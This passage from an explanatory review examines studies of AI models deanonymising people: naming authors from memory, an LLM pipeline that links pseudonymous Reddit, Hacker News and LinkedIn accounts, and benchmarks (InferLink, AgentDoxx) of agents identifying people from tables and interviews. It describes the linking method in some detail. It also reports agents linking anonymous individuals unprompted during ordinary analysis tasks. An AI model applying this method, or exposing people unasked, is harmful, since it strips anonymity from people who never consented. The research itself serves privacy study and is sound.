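Familiarity predicts success partly because a model can't name somebody whose name it hasn't retained. A high familiarity rating also suggests that the training data contained a lot of writing by or about the person, which gives the model more to recognise. Models recall facts about obscure people less often than facts about famous ones for much the same reason.

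In another experiment, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and subreddit, and then tried to name the account from each imitation. It succeeded at least once for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments. It never succeeded for the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. The model seems to have retained enough about how some individuals write to imitate them recognisably. However, the same model did the writing and the judging, and an imitation can reproduce somebody's favourite topics as easily as their style.

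More reasoning mainly helps a model name authors it knows a little about. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 Reddit comments by varying the *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model works through before it answers. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8.0% at the lowest setting to 38.2% at the highest. For very familiar accounts it stayed just under 90% at every setting, and for unfamiliar ones it was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 7.7%. The size of the increase for slightly familiar accounts is uncertain because there were only 19 of them, but the pattern is consistent with the finding that extra reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones.

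### Topic or style

A reviewer who complains that a paper ignores a particular obscure theorem may be identifiable even if their writing style is ordinary. In one case in the study, Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of a signed journal review and cited three clues: the reviewer's description of their own specialty, a reading of a technical debate that narrowed the field to a few specialists, and spelling and phrasing that ruled out most of those. The first two clues are ordinary quasi-identifiers, and only the third is stylistic. This is weak evidence of how the model identified the reviewer, because a model's explanation of its answer may not match how it reached that answer.

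Desai and colleagues tried to measure directly how much a paper's topic helps a model name its author, using 34 new papers that their detection software judged to be human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each paper and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, one junior and one senior. One of the two was a co-author for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model was instead given the full text and asked to name an author, it was right for 76%.

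The researchers conclude that naming a paper's authors takes the full text and not just its topic. The keyword result supports this, since knowing roughly who works in an area was clearly not enough. But the abstract alone was enough for 53% of the papers, and an abstract is mostly content. The rise to 76% with the full text doesn't isolate style either, because the full text also contains methods, examples and citations. The tests also differed in that the model had two guesses in the topic tests and one in the full-text test. With 34 papers, each paper accounts for about three percentage points.

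Citations of one's own work are the most obvious clue to who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the journal reviews that contained a self-citation and 17% of those that didn't. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained one, so self-citation can't explain most of the correct identifications. Rewriting texts to disguise their style reduced accuracy but didn't eliminate it, which again suggests that the models use both style and content.

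The lack of a candidate list also matters less in a small field. An ICML review shows that its writer is a machine learning researcher, and its technical remarks may narrow the candidates to a few dozen. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes a journalist who argues that anonymous peer review won't survive because each discipline has so few possible reviewers. One reader replied that specialists can often guess the writer from topic and style without AI. On Reddit, too, Fable 5.2 did best in specialised technical communities. It named the account behind 79% of comments in the C++ subreddit, but only 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have favoured programming forums when choosing training data, so small community size may not be the only reason for the difference.

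### Wrong names

The test pushed models to give their best guess even when unsure, and Fable 5.2 gave no name for only 6.9% of documents, so most of its misses named someone who did not write the text. In *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 一水 (2026) imagines an author who, angry about a rejection, asks a model who wrote the review and ends up blaming an innocent colleague.

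Each answer came with a confidence level, so a user could discard the answers with low confidence. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time in the quarter of answers where it gave a confidence of 25% or more. A user who kept only those answers would have nearly 800, including about four-fifths of all the correct names. Most of the wrong names would be gone, but about 100 would remain.

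Desai and colleagues describe confident answers as almost always right, noting that only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence. But that is a share of all its answers, most of which were far less confident, so it doesn't show how often an answer given with 80% confidence is wrong. The share was also much higher for other models, at 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model had the highest average confidence and was usually wrong, so users can't rely on a model's confidence unless someone has first checked how accurate that model is.

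Asking again doesn't produce a stable answer either. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%. When it was always wrong, it usually gave a different username in each run.

### Who is exposed

The risk is clearest for people with years of public writing under one name or username, such as established novelists, senior researchers and regulars of a technical forum. The blog post *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* relays an earlier anecdote that fits this, in which a journalist reported that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked her first among the likely authors for a 125-word passage from an unpublished essay. She has published a great deal, so her experience is weak evidence about people who haven't.

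In the study, the models mostly failed to identify people with little public writing. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by authors it didn't recognise, and Fable 5.2 identified only 26% of the Reddit users even once. The 31% score for comments is higher because the most active users wrote more of them. Having little public writing may protect people less in future, since Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit accounts as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

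The Reddit test matched comments to usernames rather than real names, so it measured linking and not re-identification. The comments also came from communities where those accounts normally post. The study did not test whether models could link a second account that someone opens to discuss a divorce, where they will write about other things and perhaps in another tone. The ICML test comes closer to that case, because the models had to recognise people from their reviews, a kind of writing they had mostly never published under their own names. But the reviewers were still writing about their own field, which gave the models clues to their identity.

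Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, naming the author for 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words and came from 32 mostly technical and academic subreddits, and the researchers had filtered out sensitive disclosures. The results may not carry over to a few lines about an illness or an employer.

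## Matching accounts within a fixed pool of candidates

Most people have published too little for a model to recognise their writing from memory. But if someone supplies a set of profiles, a program can look for the one that belongs to the same person as a given account, without prior knowledge of anybody.

Lermen and colleagues ran three experiments with fixed pools of roughly 10,000 to 89,000 candidates. In each, a program received a *query profile* and searched the pool for the same person's other profile. It could name one candidate or abstain. Because the pool was fixed and the answers were known, the team could switch parts of the method on and off to measure what each added. They also built an agent that searches the open web, but there they could not control the pool or separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

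### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The method follows the same outline as Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings, but uses language models for most of the work. In the first stage, *extract*, a model reads a person's posts and summarises any details that might help identify the person, such as a home town, a profession or an unusual hobby.

A language model could in principle compare every query with every candidate, but in the largest experiment that would have taken 88 million comparisons. The *search* stage therefore uses a cheaper measure of similarity. It turns each summary into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a model computes in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Looks after sick animals" and "veterinary surgeon" share no words, yet their embeddings should be close. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

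cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√(Σ Aᵢ²) × √(Σ Bᵢ²))

The result is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if each text had only two, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) would have 0.28. The program keeps the 15 or 100 candidates closest to the query, depending on the experiment.

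In the *reason* stage, a model reads the shortlisted profiles and picks the most likely match. Embeddings capture overall resemblance, so two vets from neighbouring towns may score almost the same. A model that reads both summaries can tell the vets apart because one has twins and the other has no children.

The last stage, *calibrate*, gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the program abstains if the score is below a chosen threshold. Lermen and colleagues report recall at thresholds set for 90%, 98% and 99% precision.

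### From a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account

The first experiment imitates an attacker who knows someone's name and career and wants to find what they post under a username. Some users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, link to their LinkedIn page. The researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles linked this way, and the program had to find the matching accounts among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. Before the test, a model removed names, web addresses and account handles from the Hacker News data and replaced the names of distinctive projects with general descriptions. It left in employers, universities, places and colleagues' names because none of these leads directly to the writer.

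For comparison, the team adapted the Netflix method to 332 attributes, including programming languages, employers and schools. This classical method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the queries. But its scores distinguished right matches from wrong ones so poorly that at 90% precision it found only one person.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
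|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, search alone found about 43 of the 987 people, and adding reasoning raised that to 445. Reasoning doubled recall at the loosest threshold and multiplied it by ten at the strictest. Search is good at ranking the right person near the top, but a strict threshold requires telling a correct match from a close lookalike, and a model has to read the profiles to do that. Extra reasoning effort made no difference at 90% precision but a clear difference at 99%.

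The 45.1% recall is less certain than its confidence interval of 42.1% to 48.2% suggests, because the interval treats the threshold as fixed. At that recall, 99% precision allows only four wrong matches, so one more high-confidence error would force a higher threshold, which could exclude dozens of correct matches. In the paper's test of different pool sizes, recall at 99% precision with all 89,000 candidates is 33.0%, well below the interval. At 90% precision the two results are close (54.2% and 55.2%), so that figure is safer to rely on.

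Because so few errors are allowed, mistakes in the ground truth matter too. The researchers found four more unlinked accounts belonging to people in the sample and counted them as correct answers. If they missed any others, they counted the program's correct matches to those accounts as errors.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the classical method. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for long lists of dated ratings, but here it had to work with a career reduced to yes-or-no attributes. Part of the improvement therefore comes from giving the newer method richer information rather than from better matching.

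### Films on Reddit and on Netflix

The second experiment removes that difference by giving both methods the same data. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted during 2024 in both the site's main film community and at least one of five smaller ones, such as one for horror films. A model reduced each user's posts to a list of films with dates and ratings, usually estimating the rating from the tone of the comment. The program then had to match each person's list from the main community to their list from the smaller ones.

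At 99% precision, the full method linked 2.8% of the users and the classical method linked none. At 90% precision, the full method linked 8.5%, and its recall rose with the number of films a person had discussed in both places: 3.1% for one film, 8.4% for two to four, 23.2% for five to nine and 48.1% for ten or more. The 14% of users with five or more shared films accounted for 45% of the correct matches.

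These figures exclude people who didn't discuss any of the same films in both communities, since no method could match them on films alone. Recall across all users who post in both communities would therefore be lower. But real users rarely discuss only films, and an attacker would also have their other posts.

The 48.1% for ten or more films comes from a harder task than the one in the original Netflix study, where eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records. The "known" ratings in that study were slightly altered copies of the ones in the record. On Reddit, the model has to guess a rating from each remark, and someone may praise a film in one community in March and mention it only in passing in another in October.

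Ko and colleagues reran the Netflix attack with agents. They drew three samples of 1,000 subscribers, gave the agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, and asked it to find that subscriber's record in the sample. Each rating had a 50% chance of being shifted by one star, and each date was moved by up to 21 days. The agent could run code but had no web access, and the researchers told it in ordinary language to compare films, ratings and dates. They ran the classical program on the same data, with two different limits on the date error it would tolerate.

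| Known ratings | Classical program | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

All the methods do well with four or more ratings, so the only large gap between them is at two. With two ratings, Claude 4.5's result varied much more between the three samples than GPT-5's (±19 points against ±5). Ko and colleagues found that when Claude 4.5 failed, it often left several plausible candidates unresolved, whereas GPT-5 went on to use weaker hints such as how close the dates were.

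Part of GPT-5's lead may come from guessing more often. The classical program abstains in close cases, and abstentions count as failures in the success rate, just as wrong answers do. Every target had a record in the sample, so guessing could only help. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is in the data might prefer the classical program because it abstains when the match is unclear.

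The samples were also much smaller than the full Netflix release, which makes matching easier for every method. The rerun is better evidence of how much expertise the attack requires. In 2008 two researchers had to design a scoring formula and tune its settings, while GPT-5 did at least as well from a general description of the task. Its training data very probably included descriptions of the original attack, but anyone who asks it to repeat the attack could read about the original too.

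### One history cut in two

For the third experiment, Lermen and colleagues divided each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later part and discarded a year of comments in between, so that the program couldn't match people by their reactions to the same news or by a passing circumstance such as a job hunt. The program had to link 5,000 users' earlier comments to their later ones, in a pool that also contained the later comments of 5,000 other users.

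This resembles someone abandoning an account and later starting a new one. The program had a lot of text to compare, because the researchers included only people with at least 200 comments spread over three years or more, and at least 100 on each side of the gap.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
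| Search alone | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and ranking | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

The classical method performed poorly partly because it used only the communities each user had posted in. Search alone ranked the right candidate first for about 60% of the queries and in the top 15 for about 80%. A model then chose from those 15, so recall could not exceed about 80%.

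Calibration made the biggest difference. Embedding similarity was a poor guide to whether a match was right. When the researchers added 5,000 users who had no match in the pool and ranked everyone by similarity to their closest candidate, the ranking barely separated users who had a match from those who didn't. So they had a model compare proposed matches two at a time and judge which was more plausible. Over 15 rounds, each proposed match gained or lost rating points, as chess players do, and the researchers used the final ranking as the measure of confidence. This raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%.

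This kind of ranking needs many proposed matches to compare, so it suits someone who wants to link thousands of accounts but is useless against a single target. It also does not always help. In the film experiment, GPT-5.2 had already judged each match, and ranking the matches with a smaller, much weaker model gave less than half the recall at 90% precision that GPT-5.2's own confidence scores did.

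### When most people have no match

In all the results so far, every query had a match in the pool, but most professionals have no Hacker News account. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision falls as matches become rarer:

Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

- π is the share of queries that have a match in the pool.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those queries for which the program names the right candidate. It is the same as recall.
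- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of those same queries for which the program names a wrong candidate.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of queries *without* a match for which the program names anyone at all.

The numerator counts correct matches, and the denominator counts all the names the program gives. Suppose TPR is 0.45 and FMR and FPIR are both 0.005. If every query has a match (π = 1), precision is 0.45 / 0.455, or about 99%.

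Now suppose that only one query in 100 has a match, and that an attacker runs 100,000 queries. The program correctly identifies 450 of the 1,000 people who are in the pool and mistakes 5 for someone else. It also attaches a name to 495 of the 99,000 people who are not in the pool. So 450 of the 950 names it gives are correct, a precision of about 47%. The program handles each group as accurately as before, but more than half of the names it gives are now wrong. If one query in 10,000 had a match, precision would be under 1%.

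An attacker can respond by raising the threshold, which lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues measured this effect on the split Reddit histories, adding 5,000 queries that had no match. They estimated that if only one query in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find about 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision. They conjecture that where very few people are identifiable, an attacker still has a reasonable chance of finding them.

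The experiment was too small to support this figure. At that rate, 100 of every million queries have a match and the program finds 9 of them, so 90% precision allows only one wrong name. The experiment included only 5,000 queries without a match. If one of those had produced a name, the estimated error rate would have been 1 in 5,000, or 200 wrong names per million. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which none of the 5,000 queries produced a name.

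Zero errors in 5,000 attempts is a good result, but by the usual 95% standard the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, the 9 correct names would come with about 600 wrong ones, for a precision of 1.5%. The true precision could be anywhere from 1.5% to nearly 100%. Lermen and colleagues warn that their estimates for rare matches vary a lot, and they made them only for search alone and for search with reasoning. They couldn't make them for the strongest version because its ranking depends on which other queries are in the batch.

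Every query in the LinkedIn and film experiments had a match in the pool, so these experiments can't measure FPIR. Their precision figures apply to an attacker who already knows that the target is in the pool, such as an employer who is sure that one of the staff wrote a post.

### Larger pools and closer lookalikes

Recall also falls as the pool grows. In the LinkedIn experiment, still at 90% precision, it was 82% with 100 candidates, 68.3% with 1,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. Search alone dropped faster, from 47.6% with 1,000 candidates to 26.6% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to the results for the full method, where N is the number of candidates:

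Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

The figure falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. Extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. Results for the split Reddit histories decline more steeply. A similar line through those for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates gives about 35% for a million candidates, a pool size that Lermen and colleagues consider realistic for Reddit after some initial filtering.

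They describe the Reddit projection as coarse, with large margins of error. It extrapolates from three measurements to a pool a hundred times larger, and the decline may not continue in a straight line. As the pool grows, more lookalikes compete for the same number of places on the shortlist, and if the right candidate is left off, later reasoning can't recover them. The projections also assume that every query has a match, whereas the 9% estimate assumes that matches are rare but uses a pool of only 10,000. Neither estimate covers a search of all of Reddit for people who mostly aren't there, which would combine both difficulties. Models have improved considerably since these tests, which would raise recall by an unknown amount.

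How similar the candidates are can matter as much as how many there are. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and the names of five researchers, one of whom was its last author. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chose correctly 69% of the time when the other four were picked at random across fields, but 42% when they worked on similar topics. Meta's Llama 3 chose correctly 40% of the time when the other four worked on similar topics, and 37% when a different database supplied even more similar candidates.

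With only five candidates, the choice of rivals made a difference of more than 25 points. The pool of Hacker News users is a reasonably hard test in this respect because it contains many programmers with similar careers. A pool of one company's engineers would be far smaller, but its members would also share an employer, a city and much of their vocabulary.

### How typical the test users are

All 987 people in the LinkedIn experiment had published the link that the program had to rediscover. Someone who does that has little reason to be vague about their employer or home town, and deleting the link afterwards doesn't make their posts any vaguer. When Lermen and colleagues summarised their work in an online post, one reader objected that the test users weren't trying to stay anonymous. Another comment described the team's separate test on redacted interviews as the closest to a proper test.

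The paper accepts that its recall figures may be too high for this reason, but argues that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for ordinary users, because a well-calibrated program abstains when a profile is vague and so should not make more mistakes on cautious people. It concludes that any name the program gives is likely to be right, whatever the setting.

The argument about the error rate is plausible, at least where the pool has no closer lookalikes, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it because precision also depends on recall. If the users in the worked example above were cautious, so that recall was 5% instead of 45%, and the two error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 99% to 91% when everyone has a match, and from 47% to 9% when one query in 100 has a match. To keep the same precision, the attacker would have to raise the threshold and would find even fewer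 people.

The split histories avoid this kind of selection, since their owners had not linked their accounts to anything else. But two halves of one account are likely to be more alike than two separate accounts. A person who opens a second account to ask about debts may avoid mentioning the town and hobby that appear on the first, but has little reason to do so within a single account. The one-year gap removes some of the similarity, but not the similarity that comes from writing for the same audience under the same name.

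Lermen and colleagues reply that the method works across a broad range of set-ups, which suggests that the results do not depend on the details of any one. This would be more convincing if the set-ups erred in different directions, but all three rely on people who were not trying to keep their two profiles apart, and so probably overstate how easy it is to link the profiles of people who are trying. Recall at 99% precision also ranges from 2.8% to 45.1%, which makes it hard to predict recall for an untested group of users.

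One small exclusion may bias the results in the same direction. The model that summarised the Reddit histories refused to process 83 users because of inappropriate content, so the researchers dropped them. These are probably among the accounts that people most want to keep separate from the rest of their lives.

Researchers can't test on real pseudonymous users without either breaching their privacy or getting their cooperation. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) worked with consenting volunteers, who could judge what an agent had found out about them.

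### What the models had already seen

Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have been trained on Reddit and Hacker News, though not on LinkedIn. The links they removed from the Hacker News profiles had been public, so a model might have been trained on some of them. A model that recognised an account from training could match it without using any of the evidence in the two profiles.

The paper's main reply is that more reasoning effort improves the results, which memorisation alone would not explain. In the film experiment, high effort raised recall at 99% precision from 1.4% to 2.8%. But Desai and colleagues found that extra effort also helps models name authors from memory. The gain therefore can't show whether the models match accounts by inference or from memory.

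The design of the experiments is somewhat better evidence that the models weren't relying on memory. In the Reddit tests, they mostly compared short summaries and lists of films, which contain much less that a model could recognise than the original comments do. If the models had still been recognising accounts, recall in the film experiment should have been higher than 2.8% and less dependent on the number of shared films. This isn't conclusive, because people who discuss many films also post more, so a model is more likely to remember them.

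Gloire and Mitra tried to rule out memorised texts by using papers from 2024 and 2025 and models whose training data, according to their documentation, ended in 2023. They removed papers that had appeared earlier as preprints, then manually checked 200 of the rest and found earlier public versions of only 0.5%. The models' 42% is therefore hard to explain by memory of the papers themselves. However, the models were given only the names of the five candidates, so they must have relied on what they had learned from those researchers' earlier work. The study therefore shows only that a model can attribute an unseen text to someone it already has information about from training.

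Gloire and Mitra also gave the task to twenty graduate researchers, who chose correctly 11% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so something other than a lack of expertise probably misled them, and the comparison is weak evidence of how much better the models are than people.

Lermen and colleagues add that even if memorisation plays a part, the threat is no smaller for users of platforms that are in the training data. Someone with years of posts on Reddit is exposed whether a model remembers the posts or compares them. The point is less relevant to text that no model has trained on, such as a company's internal chats or the posts of someone who joined a forum last month. The three experiments apply to such text only to the extent that the matches came from comparing profiles, and the researchers could not measure how many did. A test on accounts that began posting after a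 model's training ended would give a better indication of how well matching works without memorisation.

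## Benchmarks that show when agents link and what web search adds

In the matching experiments, the researchers told each program to look for the same person in two places. An agent doing an ordinary task, such as comparing two company spreadsheets, may link people without being told to. The experiments also left open how much the models relied on memory. Two 2026 benchmarks address these points by keeping the data the same and changing one condition at a time. In InferLink, Ko and colleagues vary the user's request. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) give models the same interviews with and without web search.

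### Two tables with one person in common

Each InferLink test uses two invented tables. One describes people known to an organisation, such as its customers, and the other holds anonymous records, such as product reviews. Each table has ten records with nine features each, and exactly one person appears in both.

Five of the features appear in both tables. None of them is a direct identifier. Three are fairly common, and two are rare enough to narrow the possible matches sharply. Each table also has four features of its own, which the user's task is supposed to depend on. Ko and colleagues discarded any scenario in which one table alone was enough for the task, or in which an analyst would have no plausible reason to hold both.

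The shared features provide one of three kinds of cue. *Intrinsic* cues describe the person, such as the kinds of product they buy and an unusual number of refunds. *Coordinate* cues concern places and times, such as when someone starts work and when they entered a restricted area. *Hybrid* cues mix the two. Each kind has 20 pairs of tables.

Every pair of tables comes with three requests. In the paper's example, the tables are a shop's purchase history and a log of anonymous product reviews. The ordinary request is a marketing question about whether customers who actively review products also spend more over the long run. In the open search, the user wants to check for fraud and asks whether any customers appear in both tables, without singling anyone out. In the targeted search, the user suspects one customer, CUST-2847, of posting anonymous reviews to push up ratings, and asks for that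 customer's record among the reviews.

Ko and colleagues ran three models from 2025 as agents and counted a test as a success if the agent identified the shared person at any point in the conversation. The table shows the share of successes in each set of 20 tests.

| Request | Kind of cue | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Intrinsic | 45% | 15% | 80% |
| Ordinary | Coordinate | 25% | 25% | 70% |
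| Ordinary | Hybrid | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Open search | Intrinsic | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Open search | Coordinate | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| Open search | Hybrid | 40% | 85% | 100% |
| Targeted search | Intrinsic | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Targeted search | Coordinate | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| Targeted search | Hybrid | 80% | 95% | 100% |

(For o4-mini's open search with hybrid cues, the paper's appendix gives 50% instead of 40%.)

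Each figure comes from only 20 tests, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%, and most differences between kinds of cue are too small to interpret. The differences between models are much clearer. Across all the ordinary requests, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person in 46 of 60 tests, o4-mini in 24 and GPT-5 in 8.

GPT-5's total rose to 51 of 60 in the open search. The tables were the same, so it could find the match but mostly didn't when nobody asked for one. o4-mini's total rose only to 29, and Ko and colleagues attribute its failures to overlooked cues and wrong choices, not to restraint.

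The agents never refused an ordinary request and seldom refused an explicit one. The main exception was GPT-5, which refused 5 of 20 targeted searches with coordinate cues. These refusals explain most of the drop in its score from 90% in the open search to 65%. Ko and colleagues suspect that combining places and times with a specific target looks like surveillance, which safety training teaches models to avoid. The other OpenAI model, o4-mini, also refused most often in this condition (4 times out of 20), which fits that explanation, though the numbers are small. Refusing also didn't always prevent identification. In the open search with hybrid cues, Claude 4.5 refused once but still scored 20 out of 20, so it must have declined to link anyone and identified the right person in the same conversation.

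### Links that nobody asked for

InferLink's most novel results are for ordinary requests. An analyst who asks whether reviewers spend more could receive an answer that also reveals which customer wrote a particular set of anonymous reviews, which neither the analyst nor the customer would have expected.

However, such a link may not be a by-product. Ko and colleagues designed each task to need information from both tables, and the most direct way to compare people's reviews with their spending is to find the same people in both. An agent that does this may simply be answering the question as asked. They also describe the scripted conversation as eliciting a guess about identity, so later turns may steer the agent towards a match more than the opening question does.

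GPT-5's results suggest that linking was avoidable. With hybrid cues, it linked nobody and averaged 0.82 out of 1 for completing the ordinary tasks. Claude 4.5 scored 0.98 and linked the shared person in 80% of the tests, but linking doesn't explain its higher score, because o4-mini linked people far more often than GPT-5 did and scored only 0.72. The score measures task completion, not the quality of the analysis. In the customer-review example, though, a single matched customer couldn't show whether reviewing and spending are related, so the link would have exposed someone without answering the question.

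These rates come from three models under one set of instructions. How readily an agent links people unasked depends on its training, which can change with every release, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Still, a test that uses only explicit requests can miss a large difference between models. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 had similar results in the open search (51 and 55 out of 60), but under ordinary requests Claude 4.5 linked people almost six times as often as GPT-5.

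### Whether this counts as re-identification

Ko and colleagues describe InferLink as a test of identity reconstruction. In the customer-review example, a successful agent connects an anonymous reviewer to a customer number, CUST-2847. Strictly speaking, this is linking rather than identity reconstruction, because the number is not a name. But the shop can look up the name, so the reviewer is no longer anonymous to the shop.

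The small size of the tables is a bigger problem. A targeted search has only ten candidates, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time, whereas Lermen and colleagues searched pools of up to 89,000. Features that single out one customer among ten might fit hundreds in the full database of a large shop. *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images* (Venkatesaramani, Malin and Vorobeychik, 2021) shows how much pool size can matter. The researchers tried to match photographs of 126 people to their genomes using visible traits such as hair and eye colour. The success rate reached 25% with about ten genomes to choose from, and was negligible with more than a hundred.

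Like the LinkedIn and film experiments, InferLink guarantees that there is a match to find, so it can't show how often an agent would claim a match when none exists. An analyst with two real spreadsheets often doesn't know whether anyone appears in both. Ko and colleagues also left out near-duplicates, people similar enough to be confused with the target, which they list as a limitation.

InferLink is therefore better evidence of whether agents *will* link people than of how well they can. "Linking" is the more accurate word for what it measures. A spreadsheet formula could often find one overlap among ten records, but the agents' willingness to link unprompted could matter just as much with larger tables.

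### Interviews with a known answer

AgentDoxx tests the much harder task of naming a person from an anonymised interview, with the whole internet as the candidate pool. When Wen and Li tried to identify people in a real collection, they found that anonymised interviews rarely come with the participants' names, so they built artificial interviews about real people.

Wen and Li started from r/IAmA, a Reddit community where people say who they are and invite questions. They kept 822 people whose posts linked to at least one working web page with usable information. A language model listed facts about each person from those pages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then wrote an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. Each interview follows the same eight core questions, which they derived from real interviews that Anthropic published.

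The model was instructed to describe direct identifiers instead of stating them. Two other models then checked for details that still revealed the person's identity or contradicted the source, and people reviewed the flagged details. The reviewers considered how the speaker was connected to each detail. For example, they removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. They also removed all personal names, including those of colleagues and co-authors.

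About 31% of the listed facts appear explicitly in the interviews, 22% appear indirectly and 48% are missing. Nearly half of the facts that appear are in the first answer, where people describe their work.

Wen and Li checked whether the artificial interviews were realistic by recruiting 30 people to judge 50 of them alongside 50 real ones. The judges were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. They labelled 69% of the real interviews and 70% of the artificial ones as real.

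This is good evidence that the interviews sound natural, but the judges didn't assess how much identifying detail a real participant would reveal. GPT-5.4-mini had instructions to include as many facts as it could without disrupting the conversation. People who know a company will publish their interview might well say less about themselves.

### How often the models named the right person

Wen and Li tested nine models in 15 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned and whether it could search the web. They told every model to identify the interviewee. Eleven configurations had web search, all through the same service and with the same search limit. They removed any results from r/IAmA because these could have led straight to the answer.

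The best five configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. They were Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run. Their average time per interview ranged from 41 to 258 seconds, so longer searches evidently didn't produce more correct names. Within the same model, raising the reasoning setting from the lowest to the highest tested did help, lifting GPT-5.6 Terra from 38.9% to 48.1% and GPT-5 Mini from 24.8% to 38.7%.

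A model could suggest several people for one interview, and Wen and Li counted the answer as correct if any of them was right, so the accuracy of the models' single best guess would be somewhat lower. They also accepted any name that scored at least 0.80 against the correct name on a standard measure of spelling similarity. This rule is generous, since "David Miller" and "David Moore" score about 0.89, but it probably adds few false successes because a wrong guess will seldom share the right person's first name.

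### What search adds to memory

Without web search, the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. Search therefore added somewhere between 19 and 33 percentage points for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which were both among the best five models with search.

When the models named people without search, they must have relied on what they retained from training. Desai and colleagues also found that models can name authors from memory, but those authors had written the texts themselves, so their style could have helped. In AgentDoxx, GPT-5.4-mini wrote all the interviews, so the models must have recognised people from facts about their lives and careers, not from their style. A real interview would contain both those facts and the person's own way of speaking, so in this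 respect AgentDoxx may make identification harder than it would be in practice.

Search can help by supplying a name the model didn't have or by confirming one it already suspected. Wen and Li separated the two by checking whether the right name first appeared in the model's own search queries or in the results. They called it *discovery* when the name appeared in the results first, and *corroboration* when the model had used the name before seeing any result that contained it.

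Kimi K3 discovered the name in 19.1% of all interviews and corroborated it in 22.4%. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 20.8% and 20.9%. The remaining correct answers involved no search for the name. For both Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at high reasoning effort, discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration. Although all five configurations were about equally accurate, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash relied much more on memory than the other three.

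A rerun without search supports this distinction. Kimi K3 was still right on 81% of the interviews where it had used search to corroborate a name, compared with 25% of those where it had used search to discover one. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 80% and 18%. The models' successes in the discovery cases suggest that they occasionally had more information than their first searches revealed.

Models that failed usually hadn't found a page about the right person. Even the most successful configuration retrieved the interviewee's name in only 53.3% of the interviews. When the name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person in 91.2% of cases overall, and every search-enabled configuration except Llama-4 Maverick (80.2%) was above 88%.

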